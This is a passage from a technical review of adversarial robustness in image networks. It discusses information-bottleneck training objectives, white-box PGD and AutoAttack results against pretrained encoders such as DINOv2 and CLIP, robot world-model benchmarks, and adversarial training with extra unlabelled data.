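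Whether robust networks are more brain-like overall depends on the measure. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that adversarial robustness was the only measure tested that predicted how well a network could model neural responses to naturalistic images. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, matched human brain scans more closely. But *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) found that robust and ordinary networks predicted scans of human visual areas about equally well, while perturbations too small for people to notice shifted the ordinary networks' predictions far more. A good match on ordinary photographs evidently doesn't show that a representation is stable.

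Qian and colleagues looked only at information relevant to the task. For each pair of categories, they found the direction that best separates the two categories in a macaque's neural recordings and in a network, then correlated the positions of individual images along the two directions. The two macaques had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. Ordinary networks averaged 0.29 with the macaques, and adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27. The adversarially trained networks agreed more with one another, at 0.69. Networks trained on larger or more varied data averaged 0.24 with the macaques, so broader training didn't improve the match either. The study recorded only 100 neurons from each of two monkeys, so small differences between these averages mean little.

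People's choices also differ from those of robust networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be near 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match any given answer. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These networks matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

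Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, reversed the comparison and asked whether brain-like networks are more robust. They ran AutoAttack on 118 networks with perturbations of up to 1/255. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy.

To learn whether a brain-like representation causes robustness, researchers have to change the representation and then attack the network. Joel Dapello and colleagues trained networks to match IT recordings, which according to Qian and colleagues improved both robustness and agreement with human behaviour. *Monkey upload* takes the same approach with recordings from several stages of the macaque visual system. Earlier, in 2020, Dapello and colleagues put a simulation of the primary visual cortex in front of ordinary classifiers and reported greater robustness. Hoak and colleagues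 had to leave all seven of those models out of their comparison because altered or masked gradients kept AutoAttack from running on them. They suspect that the earlier results overestimated the models' robustness.

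## Training that limits or raises the information a representation carries

Researchers can directly test whether the amount of information in a representation affects robustness by including that amount in the training objective and then attacking the trained network. Some have trained networks to keep less information about the input, and others to keep more.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. It asks for a representation $Z$ that tells as much as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the input $X$:

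$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of each bit kept about the input. Neither term can be computed directly for images, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds that a network can train on. Their encoder turns an image into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of the representation, then draws the entry at random from that Gaussian. The loss for one image is

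$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy averaged over the random draws, and lowering it raises a lower bound on $I(Z;Y)$. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the image's Gaussian from a standard Gaussian. $I(Z;X)$ is the average divergence of the images' Gaussians from the overall distribution of $z$, which is unknown. Replacing that distribution with a standard Gaussian cannot lower the average, so the average penalty is an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$.

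The noise limits how much information the representation carries. If one entry has a total variance of 1 across all images and noise draws, it can carry $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.01)$, or about 3.3 bits, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, it can carry about half a bit. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image carries no information about the image and incurs no penalty.

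Alemi and colleagues expected this to help against attacks, because a small perturbation should get lost in the noise. But the objective doesn't limit how far a small change in the pixels moves the mean. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, point out that rescaling the input doesn't change which features the bottleneck extracts. In the earlier toy example, with cats at (1, 0.01) and dogs at (−1, −0.01), an encoder can identify the animal with one bit by keeping only the sign of either the first, visible feature or the second, faint one. The bottleneck objective gives both encoders the same score, although an attacker can reverse the second feature with a change of 0.02.

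### First results and a re-evaluation

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues reported that their networks were much more accurate than an ordinary one under FGSM and under an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches for the smallest successful $\ell_2$ perturbation. The second attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. The new networks resisted it even when $\beta$ was close to zero, so the penalty on information can't explain all of the effect. Alemi and colleagues attributed the rest to the classifier's roughly quadratic shape.

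The ImageNet experiments used bottleneck layers trained on the frozen features of an existing network. The best version kept about 45 bits per image and classified 80.12% of images correctly, compared with 78.75% for the same layers without a bottleneck. An attack then altered 30 images to get them classified as "soccer ball". It always succeeded against the ordinary layers, with an average $\ell_2$ change of 6.45. Against the bottleneck, it needed an average change of 43.27 and missed the target 13 times, though all 30 images were still misclassified.

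These networks had no adversarial training, and the tests predate PGD with random restarts and AutoAttack. Ian Fischer and Alexander Alemi later reported that a tighter version, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), resisted PGD attacks better than adversarial training did, with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, including Alemi, retested both versions in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021).

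On MNIST, the original bottleneck's accuracy stayed well above 10% under FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.5, a sign that the attack was failing. With a budget of 0.2, PGD with enough random restarts reduced accuracy to zero. With a budget of 0.1, restarts could reduce the bottleneck networks' accuracy below that of the undefended networks.

On CIFAR-10, 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) from a single starting point was so unreliable an attack that some undefended networks scored above the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. When Korshunova and colleagues combined two of AutoAttack's attacks with one that targets the wrong classes in turn, the undefended networks fell to 0%. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) networks varied greatly between random seeds, and the best reached 15.8%. That figure may be too high, because the loss around that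 network's images was flat in places, which can make attacks fail. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence, but they left open whether it gives a small real gain.

They also built a task in which the bottleneck should work. One feature ranges from 0 to 10 for one class and from −10 to 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. A second feature lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The ideal bottleneck needs only one bit, which the first feature supplies. But the trained classifier also used the second feature, and an attack that shifted that feature by 1 caused errors. So training may not find the solution that relies on the robust feature, even when that solution is best under the objective.

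Later bottleneck defences don't always get such a thorough test. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) presents a method that needs no adversarial examples in training, and uses a short checklist of the usual warning signs to argue that the method's robustness doesn't come from gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) shows that such a checklist isn't enough. A defence that injects noise into the network passed all five standard checks, although its gains came mainly from gradient masking. The paper recommends adding EOT attacks to the tests.

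### Penalising sensitivity

Pensia and colleagues changed what the bottleneck penalises. They added a penalty on the representation's Fisher information about the input, $\Phi(Z \mid X)$. In one version, they dropped the penalty on mutual information altogether:

$$\min\; -I(Z;Y) + \beta\,\Phi(Z \mid X)$$

For a linear encoder with Gaussian noise of fixed size, the penalty reduces to the usual penalty on large weights. The paper's example has two measurements that average 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with variances of 2 and 0.2. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second measurement ten times the weight of the first. It is 99.0% accurate, and an attacker has to move an average input by 1.09 in $\ell_2$ distance to change the prediction. As the penalty grows, the two weights become equal, the distance rises to 1.41, the largest possible, and accuracy falls to 91.1%.

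They also prove that limiting Fisher information limits mutual information. Stable representations are therefore compressed to some degree, but the encoder that keeps one faint bit compresses its input without being stable.

In MNIST tests by Pensia and colleagues, a penalty on sensitivity raised a multilayer network's accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 from a baseline of 2.6%, without adversarial training. Accuracy fell again when the penalty was too large. Accuracy was lower under PGD but followed the same pattern, and they say that stronger attacks defeated the classifier. The experiment supports little more than the claim that penalising sensitivity makes a small network somewhat more robust.

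### The kernel bottleneck

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It compares pairs of images, asking whether those that are similar as inputs are also similar as representations. For $n$ images, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H)$$

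$K_X$ and $K_Z$ are tables of pairwise similarities, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The usual similarity score falls with distance, so stretching the representation can change HSIC, though it doesn't change mutual information. The training loss adds $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ for every layer and subtracts $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z)$.

For two classes and Gaussian inputs, Wang and colleagues prove that a low $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ limits how much a small perturbation changes the output on average. But the theorem covers a single perturbation applied to every input, while a real attacker picks a new one for each image.

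Without adversarial training, they got these results for the last hidden layer of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training loss | HSIC with input | HSIC with label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| With the label term | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| With the input term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
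| With both terms | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

The input penalty helps a great deal when combined with the label term, but it destroys the representation when used alone. Total dependence on the input is a poor guide to robustness. The most robust network depends more on its input than the ordinary one does (6.07 against 3.45), while on MNIST it depends less (15.68 against 45.29).

The 34.85% is probably too high as well, because the same attack left the ordinary network with 8.57% accuracy, while strong attacks leave such networks with about zero. Wang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at several budgets. Their method generally did best among the bottleneck methods they compared, but they call the gain without adversarial training modest.

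When the penalty is added to adversarial training, the gains are small but better supported. The paper tests it with three forms of adversarial training, two network sizes and two CIFAR datasets. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose every time, by between 0.05 and 1.5 points, averaged over five runs. With plain PGD training of the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 43.42% to 44.46%, and clean accuracy also rose by a point. The paper does not include an attack designed against the penalty itself.

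### Keeping what clean and attacked copies share

Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information*, treat a clean image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$ as two views of the same thing. The representation should keep what the views share and drop what belongs to only one of them. Their loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(x') + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(x) + \beta\, D\big(p(z \mid x),\,p(z' \mid x')\big) - \lambda\, I(z;z')$$

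$\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on each copy, and $D$ is a KL divergence averaged over both directions, which pulls the two representations together. The last term, estimated with HSIC, stops the encoder from minimizing $D$ by mapping every image to the same point. The method includes adversarial training from the start, so its results can't isolate the effect of a bottleneck.

With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, training on both copies without the extra terms gave 45.57% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adding $D$ raised this to 54.77%, and adding the information term as well raised it to 55.51%, so nearly all of the gain came from making the representation stable.

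Yu and colleagues report 57.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, which looks wrong because it is higher than the 54.30% under 40-step PGD, and AutoAttack includes a stronger form of PGD. For the four methods they compared with theirs, AutoAttack gave the lower figure. The most likely cause of the discrepancy is their network's random layer, which AutoAttack's standard version isn't built for. Under 40-step PGD, their method beat the best competing method by 1.2 points. They also attacked the representation directly, by pushing it towards that of another image, but this attack was weaker than PGD and left 69.61% accuracy at a budget of 10/255.

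### Bottlenecks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly combines bottlenecks with other methods. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, build on a method in which a small "student" network trains on attacked images and learns from a larger, adversarially trained "teacher". On CIFAR-10, the original method scored 83.25% on clean images and 51.81% under AutoAttack. Adding a second teacher trained only on clean images raised clean accuracy to about 84% and changed the AutoAttack score by at most 0.12 points. Enlarging the student from 1 million to 21 million weights had a much bigger effect, raising the original method's AutoAttack score from 44.29% to 53.52%.

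The word "bottleneck" fits this method only loosely, because the term that stands for compression is the distance between the student's features and the robust teacher's on attacked images. The student therefore learns to copy stable features, but nothing measures how many bits it keeps. Takahashi and colleagues themselves cite research finding that robustness in distillation actually comes from adversarial training.

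*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) finds that the information bottleneck is inherently vulnerable to wrong labels, because it trains a representation to keep information about whatever labels it is given. A modified version that separates clean from noisy information outperformed its baselines under both label noise and adversarial attacks.

### Raising the information that survives an attack

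Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, went in the opposite direction and trained encoders to keep as much information as possible under attack. They define the representation vulnerability of an encoder $g$ as the most information an attacker can remove:

$$\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g) = \max_{X'}\,\big[I(X;g(X)) - I(X';g(X'))\big]$$

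Here $X'$ ranges over all the ways of moving inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. An encoder that outputs 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest carries 1 bit of information. If an attacker can push enough inputs across the boundary that 80% give a 1, the information falls to 0.72 bits, and the vulnerability is at least 0.28. In the example with the visible and faint features, the bottleneck scored the two encoders equally, but this measure separates them because a budget of 0.02 can remove the whole bit from the encoder that uses the faint feature and nothing from the one that uses the visible feature.

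Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on any classifier built on such an encoder. If the labels $\mathcal{Y}$ are equally common, its error rate under attack is at least

$$1 - \frac{I(X;Z) - \mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g) + \log 2}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that someone with too little information about a label must sometimes guess wrong. The attacker reduces the information to its worst-case value, $I(X;Z) - \mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)$, and the classifier must predict the label from what remains. With ten classes and a worst-case value of zero, accuracy can be at most 30%. The most informative robust network measured had a worst-case value of 1.08 nats (about 1.6 bits), which raises the limit to 77%. The robust networks' accuracy under attack was around 50%.

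The bound implies that keeping information under attack is necessary for robustness, but not that it is sufficient. An encoder that copies every pixel loses little or no information under a small attack, yet it doesn't make the classifier on top of it any more robust.

To train an encoder, Zhu and colleagues solve

$$\max_g\,\min_{X'}\; I(X';g(X'))$$

A second network estimates the information by learning to tell matching pairs of image and representation from mismatched ones. PGD perturbs the images to lower that estimate, and the encoder then learns to raise it. This is adversarial training with information in place of the label loss, and it uses no labels. Afterwards they trained a small two-layer classifier on the 64-number representation, with labels. These are their CIFAR-10 results under PGD at 8/255:

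| Encoder | Classifier training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises ordinary information | Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.22% |
| Maximises ordinary information | Adversarial | 29.75% | 15.08% |
| Maximises worst-case information | Ordinary | 62.54% | 14.06% |
| Maximises worst-case information | Adversarial | 52.34% | 31.52% |
| Trained with labels throughout | Ordinary | 86.33% | 0.07% |
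| Trained with labels throughout | Adversarial | 70.71% | 40.50% |

The 0.22% result shows that keeping more information did not improve robustness by itself. Keeping information that survives an attack did help, even when the classifier on top was trained only on clean images. That classifier scored 27.53% at its most robust point in training, about twice its final score. Further training on clean images apparently taught it to use the fragile parts of the representation.

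The networks were small, the tests used only PGD, and full adversarial training with labels did better. Zhu and colleagues say their results aren't enough to produce strongly robust models.

### Whether both directions work for the same reason

The two designs look like opposites, but a result from Pensia and colleagues connects them. If someone adds Gaussian noise $N$ of small variance $\delta$ to the input, then

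$$I(X;Z) - I(X+\sqrt{\delta}\,N;\,Z) \approx \frac{\delta}{2}\,\Phi(Z \mid X)$$

The left side is the information that the noise destroys. Penalising Fisher information therefore penalises information that small *random* changes can remove. Representation vulnerability measures the same kind of loss under the *worst* change within a size limit. Both methods penalise this kind of loss, but one keeps information that predicts the label, while the other keeps as much information as it can.

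The experiments mostly fit this reading. When training ignored perturbations, limiting information left MNIST networks with zero accuracy under repeated PGD, and raising it left CIFAR-10 networks with 0.22%. The clearest gains came from training terms that compare an image with its perturbed copy. Robustness doesn't consistently rise or fall with the total amount of information. Zhu and colleagues estimated up to 1.75 nats in the final scores of robust CIFAR-10 networks and up to 1.25 in those of ordinary ones. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the bottleneck's usual measure of information about the input barely differed between MNIST networks trained under very weak FGSM attacks and those trained under attacks so strong that learning largely failed.

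Two results fit this pattern less well. Without training on perturbed images, the best CEB network kept 15.8% accuracy under strong attacks, and the HSIC penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 8.57% to 34.85%. Both methods may penalise sensitivity indirectly. CEB fixes the size of the noise in the representation, so the encoder can't shrink the noise to preserve faint details, and HSIC depends on distances. Gradient masking could also account for part of either figure.

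The larger doubt is whether information contributes much to the gains. The methods of Zhu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both train on attacked images, which makes networks more robust even with no information term in the loss. When Yu and colleagues applied their extra terms to the network's output probabilities, the 18-layer network scored 55.56% under PGD, compared with 55.58% when the terms were applied to its representation. The larger network's score fell from 57.52% to 56.78%. Most of the benefit seems to come from training the network to give the same answer to an image and its attacked copy, which doesn't require measuring what the representation keeps.

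## Broadly pretrained encoders attacked without robust training

Most of the encoders in these experiments learned from one fairly small dataset, usually with class labels. Many image systems now use encoders with much broader training, which was the fourth sense of "richer". People use one frozen encoder to classify pictures, outline objects, estimate depth and find similar images, so its representation must hold a good deal about each picture. Without adversarial training, small perturbations still ruined the output of these encoders in nearly every white-box test from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that breadth alone does not protect a network.

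### What each kind of pretraining keeps

Contrastive training gives the encoder two altered copies of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and teaches it to match them up. A common loss for one copy is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_+)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

where $q$ is the copy's representation, $k_+$ is its partner's, and the sum runs over all the candidates in the batch. Picking the right partner out of 4,096 takes only 12 bits, though constantly changing batches push the encoder to keep more than that. It has little reason to keep details that the alterations change, such as exact colours. CLIP matches images with captions instead, so it mainly needs what captions mention. It learned from 400 million image–caption pairs, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026).

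DINO uses self-distillation, which trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network given a different view of the same image. DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, also hides patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them. Its representation therefore has to describe the parts of an image as well as the whole.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is trained to reconstruct the missing pixels of an image from a few visible patches. Of these methods, it most directly trains the encoder to keep colour and texture.

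### White-box attacks on frozen encoders

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked the representation itself, without using the task. They ran 50 steps of PGD to make the attacked image's representation point away from the original's:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average representation over many images. Subtracting it matters because some encoders' representations all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the representations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

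The attack changed pixel values by about 2.5/255 on average. On the smallest DINOv2 model, it cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 2.0% and the overlap between predicted and true object outlines from 81.4% to 13.3%. A perturbation designed only to spoil the outlines left classification accuracy at 40.6%, so attacking the shared representation did more damage across tasks.

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked the same model through its tasks. Both papers come from one group in Geneva, but Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, found the same weakness in a DINOv2 system that looks for defects in manufactured objects. The table gives scores out of 100, before and after each attack:

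| Encoder and task | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, naming objects (Belousov and colleagues) | PGD, 50 steps, 3/255 | 94.89 | 0.00 |
| DINOv2, finding similar images (Belousov and colleagues) | PGD, 50 steps, 3/255 | 84.46 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2, finding defects (Khan and Krawczyk) | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 97.5 | 25.8 |
| CLIP, naming objects (Pulfer and colleagues) | On the representation, about 2.5/255 on average | 55.95 | 0.03 |

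The score for defects is the percentage chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen defective object above a sound one. Random guessing would score 50, so a score of 25.8 means that, under attack, the system usually ranks the sound object higher.

For masked autoencoders (MAE), Pulfer and colleagues report only the accuracy under attack, on ten easy ImageNet classes. The attack on the representation reduced accuracy to 6.2% for MAE and 0.2% for DINOv2. A copy of MAE that the researchers had fully retrained on ImageNet correctly classified 87.3% of the images made to fool the original, so the pictures were still recognisable. This doesn't show that the retrained copy is robust, since an attacker could target its new weights directly.

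The defect detector has no trained final layer. It compares each patch's entire representation with stored patches from defect-free objects, and the perturbation moves the representation far enough to disrupt that comparison. A final layer that ignores most of a rich representation therefore can't explain the detector's failure.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, prove that averaging a frozen encoder's output over Gaussian noise guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between clean and attacked representations. The strength of the guarantee depends on how stable the encoder is under that noise. They say this stability is limited without training on noise, so they add a trained denoiser and a second module that stabilizes the features.

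Belousov and colleagues instead discarded input detail. They rounded each colour value to one of three levels, spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, and blurred the result. DINOv2 then classified 90.83% of clean images correctly and 88.99% under PGD. An attack adapted to the defence lowered accuracy only to 77.33%, but as they describe it, the adaptation covers the rounding and not the blur. With blur alone, accuracy under the same attack was 67.37%. Both figures are probably too high, because an encoder behind a fixed blur is still an undefended network whose gradient an attacker can compute exactly.

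### Natural damage and deliberate attack

Pulfer and colleagues also measured how DINOv2 copes with ordinary changes to a picture:

| Change | Classification accuracy | Overlap of outlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 95.8% | 81.2% |
| Blur | 94.5% | 80.3% |
| Doubled brightness | 95.3% | 81.2% |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 88.5% | 65.7% |
| Attack on the task | 0.0% | 11.8% |

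A person would easily notice all of these except the attack. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports the same contrast for DINOv2. Pulfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which many self-supervised encoders withstood image corruption better than supervised ones, but DINO was no safer than a supervised network against attacks on classification.

The arithmetic of the cat-and-dog classifier explains much of this gap. The attacker's advantage over random changes grows from about 55 times to about 388 times for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Broad training can teach an encoder to ignore many kinds of natural damage without removing the few directions an attacker looks for. A good score on corrupted images is therefore poor evidence of adversarial robustness.

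### The forensic exception

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, May 2026) got a much better result for DINOv2 in a study of systems that detect AI-generated images. It compared detectors built on CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, another image transformer, attacking each with 14 steps of white-box PGD at 8/255. Among images that the detector had classified correctly before the attack, PGD succeeded every time against CLIP and Swin but only 62% of the time against DINOv2. The paper's own attack, which uses the encoder but not the detector's final layers, succeeded 56% of the time against DINOv2.

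Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's features are more stable because it learns from patches as well as whole images. They also point to its register tokens, extra slots that absorb stray large activations, and say that these mechanisms "likely induce a smoother loss landscape". They didn't measure smoothness or compare DINOv2 with and without registers. The three encoders also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either mechanism.

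A perturbation budget of 3/255 reduced DINOv2's object recognition accuracy to zero, so it is hard to believe that the model is intrinsically stable. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), whose experiments include models with and without registers, also describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable". Telling real pictures from generated ones may depend on features that are harder to attack, or the 14-step attack on that task may have been too short. A longer attack with restarts and a larger budget would help to settle which.

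Perturbations made using CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. This low transfer rate is useful against an attacker who doesn't know which encoder a detector uses, but it is little evidence of robustness against one who does.

### Comparing training objectives

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one. All had the same 50-layer design and learned from the same ImageNet images. The table shows five of them, with linear classifiers on the frozen encoders. The ImageNet scores under attack average over many methods, including some that apply one perturbation to every image, while the CIFAR-10 attack takes a single gradient step:

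| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 76.1% | 34.5% | 91.4% | 42.8% |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 74.6% | 40.5% | 94.7% | 33.0% |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 68.9% | 32.1% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| DINO (self-distilled) | 75.3% | 34.2% | 93.9% | 27.6% |
| SwAV (clustering) | 75.3% | 32.6% | 93.9% | 19.4% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders tend to be more robust in classification, but the evidence is thin. On ImageNet, DINO and SwAV are no more robust than the supervised network, and on CIFAR-10 the supervised network is the most robust of the eight. The two encoders with the lowest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 were also the two most robust. We would expect the opposite if features that transfer well were harder to attack. The attacks were also weak on average, since strong ones reduce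 the accuracy of ordinary supervised networks to almost zero.

The type of training objective explains little of the difference in robustness between these encoders. MoCo v3 and SimCLR use the same kind of contrastive loss, but their accuracy on attacked ImageNet images differs by 8 points. Under attack, MoCo v3 lost 46% of its accuracy with the 50-layer network and 61% with a vision transformer of similar size, while a larger transformer reduced the share DINO lost from 55% to 42%. When the researchers used the frozen encoders to outline objects, attacks removed about three quarters of each encoder's score.

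*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of what the encoder has to keep, because it compares masked training methods on the same transformer design. It found MAE, which predicts the raw pixels of hidden patches, markedly less robust than BEiT and PeCo, which predict a discrete code for each patch. The paper suggests that predicting pixels makes the encoder rely on fine detail. One result gives this some support, since MAE's accuracy was lower than the others' when a filter removed fine detail from the images. This fits the view that keeping more of the input gives an attacker more to exploit. However, diffusion pretraining also works at the level of pixels, and *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports a robustness advantage for it, so a pixel-level target can't be the whole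 explanation.

### World models

The benchmark *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) tests four agents that control simulated robots from camera images. Each agent has a world model, which compresses the image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The agents are the same size and differ mainly in how they learn the representation. Dreamer learns by reconstructing the image, R2-Dreamer by reducing repetition among its features, Dreamer-InfoNCE by using a contrastive loss, and Dreamer-Pro by assigning images to learned prototypes.

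They attacked each agent in several ways. One attack makes the state inferred from the current image disagree with the state predicted from the past. The table shows results for that attack on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) and ten from MetaWorld. Scores run from 0 to 1, and those under noise or attack average over a range of perturbation sizes:

| Agent | DMC, clean | DMC, random noise | DMC, attacked | MetaWorld, clean | MetaWorld, attacked |
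|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends "not only on clean representation quality" but also on how the training loss shapes the network's sensitivity. The DMC results barely support even this modest claim, because the clean and attacked rankings differ only in the order of the top two. The scores are also divided by a fixed number instead of each agent's own clean score, so a weaker agent starts at a disadvantage. The MetaWorld results are better evidence, because all four agents succeeded on at least 97% of clean trials but their scores under attack ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

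Across all the attacks, R2-Dreamer had the best average on both sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues offer the interpretation that less redundant features stop several parts of the state from carrying the same fragile pattern. Their 20 repeated runs vary only the evaluation, so they don't measure how much the ranking would change if the agents were retrained. Image reconstruction, which keeps the most pixel detail, came neither first nor last.

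Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, also found that clean accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. They attacked two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA before the attacks but lost less accuracy under them. The models differ in too many ways to attribute this result to their representations.

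### Model size

Larger encoders are a little less sensitive in some tests, but still very easy to fool. Pulfer and colleagues attacked four sizes of DINOv2 on the task of finding pictures of the same building. The score measures how high the right pictures rank, out of 100:

| Adjustable weights | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| 85 million | 85.7 | 1.6 |
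| 303 million | 87.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,136 million | 85.2 | 7.4 |

The largest model keeps about 9% of its clean score. Some of that may be real robustness, but a 50-step attack might also be less effective against a larger network. Belousov and colleagues ran PGD on the three smaller sizes at 3/255, and all three fell to 0.46. Çağatan and colleagues found that size did help MoCo v3, whose loss under their mixture of attacks fell from 61% to 51% with a transformer about four times as large. These results fit the law of robustness, in which size is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

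Model size helps more with ordinary image damage than with attacks. When Belousov and colleagues reduced clean images to three levels per colour, the DINOv2 model with 21 million weights lost 7.3 points on the same kind of search, while the one with about 300 million lost 0.3.

Language models show a similar benefit for changes that aren't optimised against them. *FLUKE* (2025) altered the wording of maths problems for three sizes of Llama 3.1 and measured the disruption, with lower scores being better. Spelling changes scored 10% for the model with 8 billion weights and 2% for those with 70 and 405 billion. Negation remained difficult, scoring 22%, 17% and 18% in the same order. These figures don't measure robustness to an attacker who searches for the most damaging wording, which is a harder test.

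## Adversarial training with richer data and training targets

Broad pretraining alone gives an encoder almost no protection against attacks, but it may still help a network that also trains on attacked images. Cianfarani and colleagues studied an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that much of its robustness was specific to the images it had trained on. More images, extra tasks or a more detailed training target might teach a network features that carry over to new images.

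Most of this work uses CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, so the scores are roughly comparable, although the earliest were measured with PGD and the later ones with AutoAttack.

### More images and robust pretraining

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones. An ordinary classifier first guessed a label for each new picture. A second network then trained on everything with a form of adversarial training called TRADES, whose loss for one image is

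$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second rewards giving the same answer when the image is attacked. This second term doesn't require the right answer, so unlabelled images can help.

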